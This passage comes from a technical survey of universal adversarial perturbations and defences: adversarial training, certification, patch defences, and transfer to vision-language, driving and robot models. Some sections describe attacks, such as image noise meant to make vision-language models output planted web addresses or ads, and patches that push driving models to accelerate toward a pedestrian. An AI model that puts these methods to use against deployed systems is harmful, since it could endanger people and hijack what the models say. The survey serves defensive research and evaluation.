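Each update to v uses a step size of ε, the full perturbation budget. If v starts at zero, its entries can therefore only be ε, −ε or zero. These large steps keep the attack strong as the network's weights change. When the team used the raw gradient instead of its sign, accuracy looked the same just before and after each update to v, so the updates were having almost no effect.

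Two rounds of backpropagation per batch double the training time. A faster version gets both gradients from a single round, so it takes about as long as ordinary training, but it updates v without using the newest weights. The table gives accuracies for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8. The last column shows accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack on each image separately.

| Training | Clean | Universal attack | Per-input attack |
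|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Per-input, one FGSM step | 91.4% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| Per-input, seven PGD steps | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| Universal, Adam updates of v | 94.3% | 91.6% | 2.6% |
| Universal, sign updates of v | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |
| Universal, one shared backward pass | 93.5% | 86.1% | – |

The lower-compute universal version of adversarial training matches PGD training's 86.1% accuracy under universal attack. Its accuracy on clean images is six percentage points higher, and it uses about an eighth of the computation.

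On ImageNet, with a budget of 10, universal training raised AlexNet's accuracy under attack from 3.9% to 42.0% and lowered its clean accuracy from 56.4% to 49.5%. Training with the shared backward pass did much worse here, with 28.3% under attack and 48.4% on clean images, so the second pass is worth the extra computation on a dataset of this size. Shafahi and colleagues also report 74.43% for a hardened ResNet-101, compared with 7.23% under attack for an ordinary one. They give no separate clean accuracy for the hardened network, and their wording leaves some doubt about whether 74.43% is the clean accuracy.

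### One perturbation for a group of images

Mummadi and colleagues doubted that a single, slowly changing perturbation would stay effective as the network trained. Their method, shared adversarial training, splits each batch into groups and runs a few PGD steps to find a new perturbation for each group. With one image per group, the method is ordinary per-input adversarial training.

The method relies on an ordering of average losses under the strongest attack of each kind:

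clean ≤ universal ≤ groups of 64 ≤ groups of 32 ≤ … ≤ groups of 2 ≤ per-input

Splitting a group in two never lowers the loss, because the attacker can use the old perturbation for both halves. Suppose that an attacker has only two perturbations, which give four images these losses:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation a | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Perturbation b | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

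An attacker who chooses a separate perturbation for each image gets an average loss of 3.5. With one perturbation for images 1 and 2 and another for 3 and 4, the best average is 2.5. With one perturbation for all four, it is 2. The group loss is therefore a tighter upper bound on the universal loss than the per-input loss is. In practice, a few PGD steps may not find the strongest perturbation for a group. Most of the team's runs also mix in the loss on clean images, and the mixture is no longer a bound.

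For CIFAR-10, the team used batches of 128 images, groups of up to 64, and four PGD steps, each half the budget. They capped each image's loss at about 1.6, so the attacker gains nothing by pushing the correct label's probability below 20%. An epoch takes no longer than with per-input PGD training, because the only extra work is adding up the gradients in each group.

For networks with about 90% clean accuracy, a universal perturbation needed a budget of 44.1 to cause errors on 75% of images after training with groups of 64, compared with 38.1 after per-input training. Group training had a smaller advantage on images from 200 ImageNet classes, where an undefended network had 77.6% clean accuracy and failed at a budget of 8.4. Training with groups of 32 raised that budget to 25.6 with 72.7% clean accuracy, and per-input training raised it to 23.9 with 71.8%.

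Such small differences deserve little weight, because the scores in these runs fluctuate. In one series of per-input runs, raising the training budget from 6 to 10 lowered the measured robustness from 23.9 to 13.9.

Hardening also made dominant labels less pronounced. On the hardened networks, an untargeted perturbation sent pictures to many different labels.

### One perturbation for each class

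In one test on CIFAR-10, a universal perturbation lowered accuracy on every class except birds, so training on that perturbation alone would do little to make the network more robust on bird images. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* therefore keeps a separate perturbation for each class and adds it only to training images of that class. Choosing the right perturbation requires the image's correct label, which is available during training, but an attacker without the label could not use the perturbations as intended.

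On a wide ResNet, the method reached 94.8% accuracy under attack and 94.9% on clean images. The KAIST team's own version of Shafahi's method reached 89.8% under attack, two points below the original paper's figure. On CIFAR-100, class-wise training gained 1.4 points on one network and 2.2 on another. On ten ImageNet classes, it raised a wide ResNet's accuracy under attack from 81.3% to 90.4%.

The class-wise network lost only 0.1 points, which is a reason to check whether the attack was strong enough. The KAIST team's search reduced an undefended wide ResNet to 20.2% accuracy, while Shafahi's search reduced a similar one to 9.2%, so a stronger search might also lower the class-wise network's accuracy further.

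The method may also scale poorly to many classes. In a random batch of 256 images from a thousand equally common classes, about three quarters of the classes would be missing, so their class-wise perturbations would not be updated. Most of the others would be updated from a single image.

### Repairing a network with few images

Someone who receives a trained network may have only a small set of clean images for repairing it. Sun and colleagues designed Democratic Training for this case. It is based on the entropy of a hidden layer, which measures how evenly activity spreads over the layer's units. The method converts the layer's activations into probabilities pₖ and computes the entropy as −Σ pₖ ln pₖ. Two equally active units have an entropy of 0.69, and a 90:10 split has 0.33.

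Targeted universal perturbations lower the entropy in deep layers, which suggests that a few features dominate the network's decision. On a ResNet-50, entropy fell from 7.1 to 5.6. The repair changes each clean image in small steps that lower the entropy, then trains the network to label the changed image correctly. It doesn't compute universal perturbations or need to know the attacker's target. It uses at most 5% of the training images and took 7 to 36 minutes per network.

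Across seven networks, repair reduced the average success rate of targeted perturbations from 79.4% to 2.8% and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. It worked less well on untargeted perturbations, which don't lower the entropy as clearly. After repair, these still changed 30% of labels on average, and 56% on VGG-19.

In Sun's tests, TRADES, a per-input form of adversarial training, averaged 81.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 69.3% for Democratic Training, but it reduced clean accuracy by 11 points. The choice between them depends on how much clean accuracy the owner can give up.

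All of these results for Democratic Training come from perturbations computed before the repair, which makes them too favourable.

### Cleaning the input

Another option is to leave the network unchanged and put a filter in front of it. In 2018, Akhtar, Liu and Mian proposed a perturbation rectifying network, which is designed to remove the perturbation from each picture before the classifier processes it. They trained it on universal perturbations computed for that classifier.

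Mummadi and colleagues object that this defence assumes the attacker doesn't know about the filter. An attacker who does can treat the filter and the classifier as one longer network and run the usual gradient search on it. Shafahi and colleagues point out that attackers who know about such filters have easily defeated them with per-input perturbations.

Sun and colleagues compared two more elaborate kinds of cleaning. Selective feature regeneration adds units inside the network that repair its most vulnerable features. It reduced the success rate of targeted attacks to 1.1%, but accuracy under attack was only 46.8%. DensePure removes noise from several randomised copies of the picture and takes a majority vote on their labels. It reached 80.2% accuracy under attack, but it lowered clean accuracy by 12 points and made every prediction slower. The paper reports no attacks computed against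 a network with either kind of cleaning in place.

Simple processing is not a reliable defence either. *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (2026) describes a universal attack on networks that follow an object through a video. The attack remained effective when the defender slightly blurred the frames, dropped some of them or set the network's smallest weights to zero. JPEG compression did weaken Lee and colleagues' perturbation, but they had not accounted for compression in their search.

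### Defending against patches

A patch covers a small area but can change the pixels there by any amount, so training on perturbations with a small ℓ∞ budget doesn't prepare a network for it. The direct remedy is to train on images with patches at random positions. Pérolat's team did this with fictitious play, and Metzen's team used a large store of patches that adapt during training.

Some defences limit the size of the network's internal features, because patches tend to make them unusually large. Sun and colleagues tested two such defences, and targeted attacks still succeeded 56% and 62% of the time. But those attacks made small changes across the whole image, and the defences were meant for patches.

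Sun's own repair reduced the targeted success rate of patches covering 2% of the picture from 60.1% to 1.4%, averaged over six networks. The team recomputed other kinds of perturbation for the repaired networks but does not report doing so for patches.

*LAMP* describes PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022, as using "double masking" to certify, or guarantee, its predictions. The defender prepares a set of masks chosen so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is. The network then labels the picture under each mask. If the labels disagree, the defender adds a second mask to each masked picture with a minority label, trying every mask in the set. If a minority label stays the same under every second mask, the defence outputs that label. Otherwise, it outputs the majority label.

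Suppose the network labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. When a patch is present, the mask that covers it restores the correct label, and adding any second mask leaves that label unchanged. If another mask gives a wrong label, adding the mask that covers the patch corrects it. So no single patch of the assumed size can change the final answer. The guarantee doesn't apply to larger patches or to faint perturbations that cover the whole picture.

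### What a certificate proves

An attack gives only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, since a better search might find a more damaging perturbation. A certificate gives a lower limit by proving that no perturbation within the budget can push accuracy below a certain figure.

Certifying each image separately is too pessimistic for universal attacks, which must use the same perturbation on every image. Suppose the perturbation v is a single number between −1 and 1, and the correct label's lead over the best other label is at least 0.5 + v on one image and at least 0.5 − v on another. The network might be fooled on the first image when v is −1 and on the second when v is 1, so a per-input method can certify neither. But whenever one of these lower bounds is below zero, the other is above 1. No single v can therefore fool the network on both images, which guarantees at least 50% accuracy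 on the pair.

Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, check this by linear programming. They look for the smallest t such that, for some allowed v,

0.5 + v ≤ t and 0.5 − v ≤ t

The answer is t = 0.5, at v = 0. Because t is not negative, no shared perturbation fools the network on both images. For more images, a verifier can add a yes-or-no variable for each one and solve a mixed-integer linear program to find the v that could fool the network on the most images. *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) combined this technique with linear bounds to produce the first certificates against universal perturbations.

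The linear bounds replace the network's nonlinear operations. For example, a common hidden unit computes max(0, z), which is never below αz for any α between 0 and 1. Combining such bounds across all the layers gives a lower limit on the lead that is linear in v. An exact calculation would need a separate set of yes-or-no variables for the hidden units for each image, and the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables.

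The verifier can choose each α to make the final bound as tight as possible. Banerjee and Singh's verifier, RACoon, chooses them for all the images together by solving

max over λ of min over v of Σ λᵢ · ( lower limit on the lead for image i )

where the weights λᵢ are not negative and add up to 1. This is nearly the same game as the attack that puts more weight on the hardest images, with lower limits in place of the true leads and no penalty on uneven weights. For fixed values of α, the limits are linear, so the order of play makes no difference. In the example with two images, equal weights give 0.5 for every v, which is the same answer as before.

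### From small batches to a test set

Certifying thousands of images together would take too long. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, certify five at a time and average the results. They prove that this average is also a lower bound on accuracy for the whole test set under any single perturbation. Suppose any single perturbation causes at most three errors in one batch of five and at most two in another. A perturbation shared by all ten images can then cause at most five errors, so accuracy is at least 50%. The true minimum may be higher, because the worst perturbation for one batch may do little damage to the other.

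The result applies only to the images tested. Zeng and colleagues give error bounds for extending it from a random batch of images to the whole population.

### Training for a certificate

Verifiers can prove very little about most adversarially trained networks, because the bounds become looser with every layer. Certified training includes the bounds in the training loss. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, sets a lower and an upper limit on every pixel value and carries these limits through the network. Training then pushes the network to give the correct label for every output within the final limits. This range can be much larger than the set of real outputs, so training also penalizes outputs the network can't produce, which lowers accuracy on clean images.

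CITRUS, Xu and Singh's method, reduces this problem by focusing on perturbations that could affect more than one image. For each batch of five images, it runs these steps:

1. Find a per-input perturbation for each image.
2. Add to each image the four perturbations found for the other images, one at a time.
3. Put a small box around each result, carry it through the network, and add up the losses.
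4. Update the weights to lower the total.

When CITRUS trains on an image, it uses the other images' perturbations and leaves out the image's own. The other images' perturbations should cover any perturbation that causes errors on both this image and at least one other. The small boxes contain only some of the perturbations that cause errors on the other images, so training with CITRUS doesn't prove that the network is robust. The certificate comes from running RACoon on the trained network.

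These are Xu and Singh's results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8. SABR is a certified training method for per-input perturbations.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Per-input PGD | 87.25% | 0.0% |
| Universal | 94.28% | 0.87% |
| Class-wise universal | 94.91% | 1.51% |
| SABR | 52.38% | 41.57% |
| CITRUS, including each image's own perturbation | 50.24% | 40.06% |
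| CITRUS | 63.12% | 39.88% |

(The paper's introduction gives 35.62% as the certified accuracy of CITRUS, but that is its clean accuracy on another dataset.)

CITRUS's main improvement over SABR is in clean accuracy, which is nearly 11 points higher, while its certified accuracy is slightly lower. Its clean accuracy is 31 points lower than that of universal adversarial training. The gap is smaller with a budget of 2, where CITRUS has 83.45% clean accuracy and 66.98% certified accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, with a budget of 1, it has 35.62% clean accuracy and 26.27% certified accuracy. Training on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 took about 20 hours on one graphics card, five times as long as SABR, and verification took another 11 hours. Xu and Singh don't test the full ImageNet dataset or its usual budget of 10.

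The low certified accuracy of universal training doesn't mean that an attack exists. The 94.28% clean accuracy in the table exactly matches that of Shafahi's network with Adam updates. If it is the same network, its worst-case accuracy lies between 0.87% and 91.6%. The certificate is too loose, and the attack possibly too weak, to narrow that range.

Later verifiers aim to tighten the bounds. *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* (Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, 2024) uses branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and bounds each one separately. A typical split is on whether a hidden unit's input z is above or below zero, because max(0, z) is linear on either side. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) argues that splitting on the difference between a unit's values for two inputs can work better. It studies another property, global robustness,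 and calls branch and bound "much underexplored" for problems involving several inputs at once.

Despite the word "universal" in its title, *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) uses randomised smoothing to give a separate certificate for each input. Such a certificate also covers universal perturbations within its radius, but the radius depends on the norm. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a certified ℓ2 radius of 1 on a picture made of 150,528 numbers covers every ℓ∞ perturbation only up to 1/388, or about two thirds of a grey level.

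### How claims of robustness fail

The most common mistake is to test a defence with perturbations computed before the defence was in place. Sun and colleagues did this in their main results, but they also recomputed the perturbations for six repaired networks. The repair still helped those networks, but much less than the first test suggested. The average targeted success rate was 2.6% with the old perturbations and 23.6% with the new ones. The highest rate was 40.9%. Average accuracy under attack fell from 66.5% to 48.6%.

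In another test, Sun and colleagues changed the attacker's loss to keep the entropy close to normal, and the attack's success rate on the repaired ResNet-50 stayed at 0.1% or below. The paper reports results for the same attack before and after the repair, which suggests that the team computed the perturbations on the original network. Knowing about the defence doesn't help an attacker who computes the perturbation on the wrong network, so a stronger test would use the modified loss on the repaired network.

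A weak search for perturbations can make almost any defence look effective, just as plain gradient steps made Shafahi's undefended CIFAR-10 network look more robust than it was. The network trained with sign updates had 93.29% accuracy under the 2017 algorithm, close to its clean accuracy, but 91.8% under gradient ascent.

Higher accuracy under attack than on clean images is a clear warning that a network has learned to handle that particular attack and may fail under others. Shafahi's team trained a network on one-step FGSM examples, and it had 91.4% accuracy on clean images and 95.2% under an FGSM attack. Its accuracy fell to 51.0% under a universal attack and to 0% under PGD.

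Testing a defence at only one perturbation budget can hide how quickly it fails as the budget grows. Sun's ResNet-50, repaired using a budget of 10, had 69.9% accuracy at a budget of 5, 61.7% at 10 and 36.4% at 15. These perturbations were computed for the original network, so perturbations computed for the repaired network would probably do more damage. Mummadi's score, the smallest budget that causes a fixed error rate, avoids choosing one budget in advance, but it doesn't show how accuracy changes as the budget grows.

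Finally, high accuracy under universal attack is weak evidence of per-input robustness. Shafahi's two universally trained networks had almost the same accuracy under universal attack, 91.6% and 91.8%, but only 2.57% and 17.21% under per-input PGD.

Training for one kind of robustness can even reduce the other. Mummadi and colleagues compared two hardened networks that label every pixel of a street scene and perform about equally well on clean pictures. To make the network output a chosen scene, a universal attack needed a budget of 111.7 after shared training and 62.5 after per-input training. A per-input attack needed 5.9 after shared training and 11 after per-input training.

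The team suggests that this is because a universal perturbation can only add patterns. A per-input perturbation can also weaken the edges and textures already in a picture, and shared training does little to prepare the network for that.

### A checklist for testing a defence

1. **Fix the claim.** Write down the norm, the range of budgets, the attacker's goal and what the attacker knows. Assume that the attacker knows the whole defence, including any filter.
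2. **Measure the cost.** Compare clean accuracy with and without the defence on the same held-out images.
3. **Test the attack on the undefended network.** If it does much less damage than published attacks on similar networks, fix the search before going further.
4. **Compute new perturbations for the finished system.** Run gradients through every filter and added layer. If one of them blocks gradients, use a differentiable approximation or a search based on queries. If the defence is random, average the gradient over several draws.
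5. **Vary the search.** Try sign steps and Adam, a capped loss and a cosine loss, more images, more updates and several random starts. Report the lowest accuracy found.
6. **Replay old perturbations.** Include those from earlier stages of training, and use them as starting points for new searches, because the network may have forgotten them.
7. **Plot accuracy against budget.** It should fall as the budget grows. With an ℓ∞ budget of 255 and clipping, an attacker can turn every picture white, so a network that still seems accurate at that point reveals a bug in the test.
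8. **Break the results down.** Run targeted and untargeted attacks, and score each class separately.
9. **Run a per-input attack.** Use PGD with the same budgets and report the result separately, even if the defence claims only universal robustness.
10. **Try to certify the result.** If the network is small enough, give the certified accuracy, the budget and the number of images per batch alongside the accuracy under attack.

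## Unseen networks, physical scenes and other kinds of input

An owner who follows that checklist tests one network on stored pictures. An attacker may have to compute the perturbation on a different network, print it and hang it beside a road, or use it against a system that responds in text. Universal perturbations often still work in these conditions, but usually with a lower success rate, and the size of the drop varies widely.

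### Transfer between image classifiers

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried each of their six ImageNet perturbations on the other five networks. These are their fooling ratios from 2017, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10:

| Network used to compute v | Same network | Weakest transfer | Strongest transfer | Average over the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1% | 71.8% | 50.4% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9% | 74.0% | 49.9% |
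| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2% | 46.2% | 42.9% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8% | 73.1% | 62.4% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6% | 73.5% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% | 50.5% | 47.1% |

The VGG-19 perturbation fooled every other network on more than half of the pictures, and the team concluded that it would probably fool an unknown network too. The VGG-16 perturbation did slightly better on average. For some pairs of networks the fooling rate was only about 40%, still far higher than with random noise.

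A perturbation's fooling ratio on the surrogate poorly predicts how well it transfers to other networks. The perturbation computed for VGG-19 had the lowest fooling ratio on its own network but the second-highest average on the others. Transfer was strongest between similar architectures, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. An attacker choosing a surrogate would do better to test each candidate's perturbations on a third network than to pick the candidate with the highest fooling ratio on its own network.

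All six networks are convolutional and learned the same thousand labels from the same photographs, so these figures are weak evidence about an arbitrary network today. Newer search methods such as DM-UAP and universal directions improved transfer between convolutional networks in some tests, but Lee's data-free pattern barely affected the transformer DeiT3.

### Transfer between vision-language models

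Many recent tests use models that handle pictures and text together. CLIP, for example, converts pictures and captions into lists of numbers, so that a picture and its matching caption get similar lists. ALBEF and TCL do this too, then combine the two lists in further layers. A common test is retrieval, in which the model must find the right picture for a caption or the right caption for a picture. The attack succeeds if the model's first choice is wrong.

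*Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, from January 2026, introduces HRA, an attack with two parts. The first is a universal image perturbation with a budget of 12/255. The search combines current and previous gradients with gradients from a few steps ahead, to avoid a solution that suits only the surrogate model. The second part replaces one word in each caption with a word that disrupts many captions.

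The paper also tests each part without the other. These are the success rates for finding the right picture, with a transformer version of CLIP as the surrogate:

| Target | Picture noise only | Word swap only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (the surrogate) | 89.3% | 67.9% | 95.3% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 76.4% | 74.4% | 88.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 66.3% | 61.6% | 85.7% |
| ALBEF | 21.2% | 58.0% | 70.3% |
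| TCL | 24.4% | 69.1% | 77.0% |

Most of HRA's success against ALBEF and TCL comes from the word swap, which replaces the caption's most important word. This part of the attack is also easier to explain. If HRA replaces "dog" in "a dog catches a ball", the original picture may no longer be the best match, so a model that picks another one hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

The fairest comparison with older image-only attacks uses HRA's noise alone. ETU, one of those attacks, had success rates of 17.3% on ALBEF and 21.6% on TCL. The rates for HRA's noise were only about 4 and 3 points higher than ETU's. The full HRA attack beat ETU by more than 50 points on each model.

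The noise column also shows that architecture isn't the main obstacle to transfer. ALBEF's image encoder is a ViT-B/16, like the surrogate's, yet the noise transferred far better to a convolutional CLIP model. The paper attributes this to the CLIP models being trained similarly. Resizing may also have contributed, because the noise had to be enlarged from 224 to 384 pixels a side for ALBEF and TCL.

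Captioning is a cleaner test of the noise because the model receives no text that the attacker could alter. Noise computed on CLIP, for a different dataset and task, lowered the CIDEr score of the captioning model BLIP by about a fifth, from 131.4 to 106.6. CIDEr measures how closely a model's captions agree with captions written by people.

*LAMP* attacks models that answer questions about several pictures at once. It computes perturbations using one such model, Mantis-CLIP, and adds them to two of the pictures, leaving the rest clean. The models split pictures and text into small pieces called tokens and process each token using information from others. One term in LAMP's loss increases the influence of the perturbed tokens on the clean ones, so that the damage spreads. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the attack had an average success rate of 75.8%, compared with 56.3% for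 the best earlier methods.

The success rate counts every wrong answer, so it should be compared with each model's ordinary error rate. A model that ignored the pictures and guessed among three options would be wrong 67% of the time. Perturbations normally do the most damage to the surrogate, but the rate on Mantis-CLIP, the surrogate here, was 71.9%, and it was at least as high on all six unseen models, reaching 79.9% on Qwen-VL-Chat. Some of the errors on the unseen models may therefore have had little to do with the attack. Scoring only the questions that each model answers correctly without the perturbation would settle this.

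### Disrupting an answer and controlling it

An attacker who wants a system to recommend a product or display a web address has to control its answer, not just disrupt it. Liu and Lao measured the two separately in VisInject:

1. They chose seven target phrases, including a web address and an advertisement, and three groups of two to four surrogate models. For each combination, they optimised one image to make the surrogates answer with the phrase, whatever the question.
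2. An existing network, AnyAttack, converted each of the 21 images into faint noise with a budget of 16/255. They added the noise to three photographs and four screenshots or documents.
3. They asked each model in the group 15 harmless questions about every picture, with and without the noise, and compared the answers.

A pair of answers counted as disturbed if a text-matching program scored them as less than 85% similar. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also judged how much the meaning had changed and whether any target content had appeared.

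| Model | Disturbed, by text similarity | Disturbed, by the judge | Any target content | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100.0% | 79.2% | 0.91% | 2,205 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100.0% | 56.2% | 0.95% | 735 |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 98.6% | 63.0% | 1.57% | 1,470 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.00% | 2,205 |
| All | 66.4% | 46.6% | 0.76% | 6,615 |

The noise nearly always disturbed three of the four models and never disturbed the fourth, which accounted for a third of the pairs, so the overall disruption rate of 66.4% doesn't describe any one model. The judge's figures are lower because text similarity also counts harmless rewording as disruption. Random noise of the same size would be a useful control, since it might change the wording of many answers too.

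The noise rarely controlled any model's answers. Of the 50 answers with any target content, only two contained the target phrase itself. Another 17 contained something related, such as "account number" when the target mentioned a card number, and the other 31 contained only a fragment of the theme. Each model had also been used as a surrogate to create the noise it received, so poor transfer to unseen models can't explain the low rate.

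Liu and Lao blame the conversion step, which tends to lose exact words. They also argue that target content appears mainly on documents and screenshots, where an address or account number would fit. Their counts support this second claim only for the stronger cases, if at all. The four document-like pictures had 29 of the 50 hits and the three photographs had 21, about seven per picture in each group.

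There are two other reasons to be cautious about these results. The paper describes checking the judge against a "human labeller", which was actually another language model, Claude Opus 4.7. Also, BLIP-2's answers showed no measurable change in any of 2,205 pairs. Liu and Lao suggest that its design filters out the noise, partly by shrinking the picture and averaging neighbouring pixels. A fault in the test could also produce such a uniform result, and showing BLIP-2 a completely different picture would be a quick way to check.

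Control is still possible despite the low rate. In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) attacked BLIP with full access to its weights and changed seven small squares, about 1.2% of the picture. The squares and their contents were the same for every picture. Parekh computed them from 20 photographs and tested them on 50 from another dataset. For 11 harmless target words, the attack succeeded on 94% of pictures on average. With five squares it succeeded on 84%, and with three on 52%.

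Several things could explain the difference between 94% and under 1%. Parekh optimised the final perturbation directly on the target model, with no conversion step. The squares could change by far more than 16 grey levels, which also makes them easier to see. The task seems to have been easier too, since the sample captions suggest that one chosen word anywhere in the caption was enough. Parekh tested no other model, so it is an open question whether this kind of control transfers.

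### Patches and averaging over views

Most perturbations described so far change stored pixels. Moosavi-Dezfooli's team also tried theirs on phone pictures, but added the pattern after the pictures were taken. A camera can lose a faint pattern in a real scene. Suppose a printed pattern has stripes that are alternately 10 levels lighter and 10 levels darker, each one camera pixel wide. If the camera moves back until each pixel covers two stripes, the changes average to zero and the pattern disappears.

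Physical attacks therefore usually rely on adversarial patches, which can have any colours a printer can produce. The attacker doesn't know exactly how the camera will see a patch, so the search averages over many possible views:

max over p of E[ L(θ, A(p, x, T), y) ]

Here p is the patch, T is a random change of position, size, angle or lighting, and A(p, x, T) is the scene x with the changed patch pasted in. At each step, the method, called expectation over transformation, draws several scenes and changes, averages the gradients and updates p. It extends universality from many pictures to many views of one object, but this makes the patch somewhat weaker, because a patch that has to work from every distance can't be tuned to the best one.

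Tom Brown and others showed that printed patterns can fool classifiers in the real world, and Kevin Eykholt and others used stickers to attack traffic-sign recognition, according to *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025).

### Driving

Fernandez and colleagues tested patches on three driving models that describe the road in words and recommend an action. The tests took place entirely in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one scenario, a patch on a bus shelter is meant to make the model recommend accelerating as the car approaches a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian is crossing. In the other, a patch on a billboard is meant to steer a car on a highway towards a barrier.

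The search had no gradients and used about 6,000 queries per patch. These are the success rates at the crosswalk:

| Patch computed for | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |
| All three | 64.3% | 69.8% | 63.5% |

On the highway, patches succeeded 74% to 86% of the time on the model they were computed for and 62% to 74% of the time on the others. Transfer was therefore strong in both scenarios. The attacker chose the unsafe action, so this is a form of control, but a much easier one to achieve than VisInject's because a driving model has only a few actions to recommend.

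The patch optimised for all three models did no better than the patch optimised for LeapVAD alone, but there may have been too few tests to detect a difference. Each figure for a single-model patch comes from five runs of 8 to 12 frames, so the standard error would be about 7 percentage points even if the frames were independent. Frames from the same run are similar, which makes the true uncertainty larger, so the paper's rankings of the models deserve little weight.

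The search also covered a narrow range of views. It moved the patch by at most 5 pixels and changed its brightness by at most 10%, far less than the difference between noon and dusk. The team computed a separate patch for each scenario and printed none of them. The results show that different models share a weakness in simulation, but they don't show that one poster would work on many roads.

*UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) uses faint digital noise instead of a patch. It attacks driving models that convert a camera image directly into steering and acceleration, so there are no labels to change. A natural replacement for the fooling ratio is the share of frames on which the steering angle changes by more than a chosen threshold. UniAda's search adjusts the weights on its steering and speed goals to keep progress on the two balanced.

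On 14 driving videos, some simulated and some real, the noise caused average steering errors of 29.2°, 25.6° and 3.54° on three networks. Average speed errors ranged from 11 to 22 km/h. Steering error varied eightfold between networks, so a result on one may not hold for others.

These were digital, white-box tests on stored frames, and the altered outputs did not steer a car. In a moving car, each steering error would change the camera's next frames, which could make the error grow or let the system recover. "Universal" also has a narrow meaning here, because Zhang and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each video and tested it on that video's frames. A stricter test would apply each perturbation to video from a drive that was not used to compute it.

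### A physical robot

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) includes a test on a real robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The attackers had no access to the model's weights. With a patch in view, the robot failed all three attempts at each of three tasks, which included grasping and placing objects. Moving the patch didn't restore its performance.

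Nine failures in nine runs are strong evidence that the patch had an effect, but nine runs are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. A patch that worked 72% of the time would produce nine failures in a row about one time in twenty. An ordinary printed picture of the same size would make a good control, because any unfamiliar object can confuse a robot. The paper notes that real robots have some protection that simulated ones lack, because smooth motion and mechanical slack partly compensate for bad decisions.

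### Video segmentation

Segmentation networks outline objects instead of naming them. The widely used SAM outlines whatever a user points to in a picture. Its successor, SAM2, follows an object through a video after a single prompt on the first frame. The usual score is the area inside both the predicted and true outlines, divided by the total area they cover.

In *Vanish into Thin Air*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested DarkSAM, a universal attack designed for SAM, on both SAM and SAM2 with a budget of 10/255. It reduced SAM's score by 98.25% of its original value but SAM2's by only 22.26%. They attribute the difference to SAM2's memory. SAM2 compares each frame with stored features from earlier ones, so it can still find the object when one frame misleads it. Noise made for the first frame and reused on later ones remained weak even with a budget of 32/255.

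Their own attack adds the same perturbation to every frame. Its loss function pushes each frame's features away from their normal values and makes consecutive frames look different to the network, which corrupts the memory. During the search, they vary the point or box that marks the object, so the perturbation has to work for many prompts. On three versions of SAM2, the attack reduced the average overlap on video to between 34% and 49%. This is a serious drop for precise work, but the networks still found a good part of many objects, unlike SAM under DarkSAM.

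### Speech

Vadillo's team added universal perturbations to speech recordings, with a success rate of 37.9%. That is well below the usual results on images, though the limits on perturbation size are hard to compare between audio and images.

Unlike a perturbation added to an audio file, one played in a room starts at an arbitrary point in the speech, and the loudspeaker and echoes distort it. The search can account for this by averaging over delays and echoes, much as image attacks average over views. Sadeghi and Larsson showed with a radio attack that exact timing isn't always necessary.

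### Agents that act on images

An agent chooses a series of actions, so the natural measure of damage is the reward it loses. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed pattern with noise that the attacker recomputes for every frame. The tests were run in simulation on DreamerV3, an agent that keeps a running memory of what it has seen. The attacker had full access to the weights and a perturbation budget of 24/255.

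| Attack | Reward, simulated walker | Loss | Score, Pong | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 952 | – | 21 | – |
| Fixed pattern | 731 | 23.3% | 18 | 14.3% |
| CIVA, recomputed for each frame | 704 | 26.1% | 3 | 85.7% |

On the walking task, the fixed pattern did nearly as much damage as CIVA and more than ordinary PGD on each frame, which reduced the reward by only 12.6%. A fixed pattern can do more damage than per-frame PGD because the attacker can't differentiate the reward itself and instead lowers the agent's own estimate of future reward. The perturbation that lowers this estimate most in one frame may not do the most harm over a whole episode, and the effect of a constant perturbation may accumulate in the agent's memory.

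On the video game Pong, the fixed pattern had little effect. The score is the difference between the two players' points, so an agent with a score of 18 still wins easily. Even with CIVA's score of 3, the agent outscored its opponent. The scores are averages over only five episodes.

CIVA lies between a universal and a per-input attack. It builds the noise only from 32 fixed patterns, but recalculates their strengths for each frame. When the 32 patterns were random, the walker lost only 6.9% of its reward, so the choice of patterns matters much more than their number.

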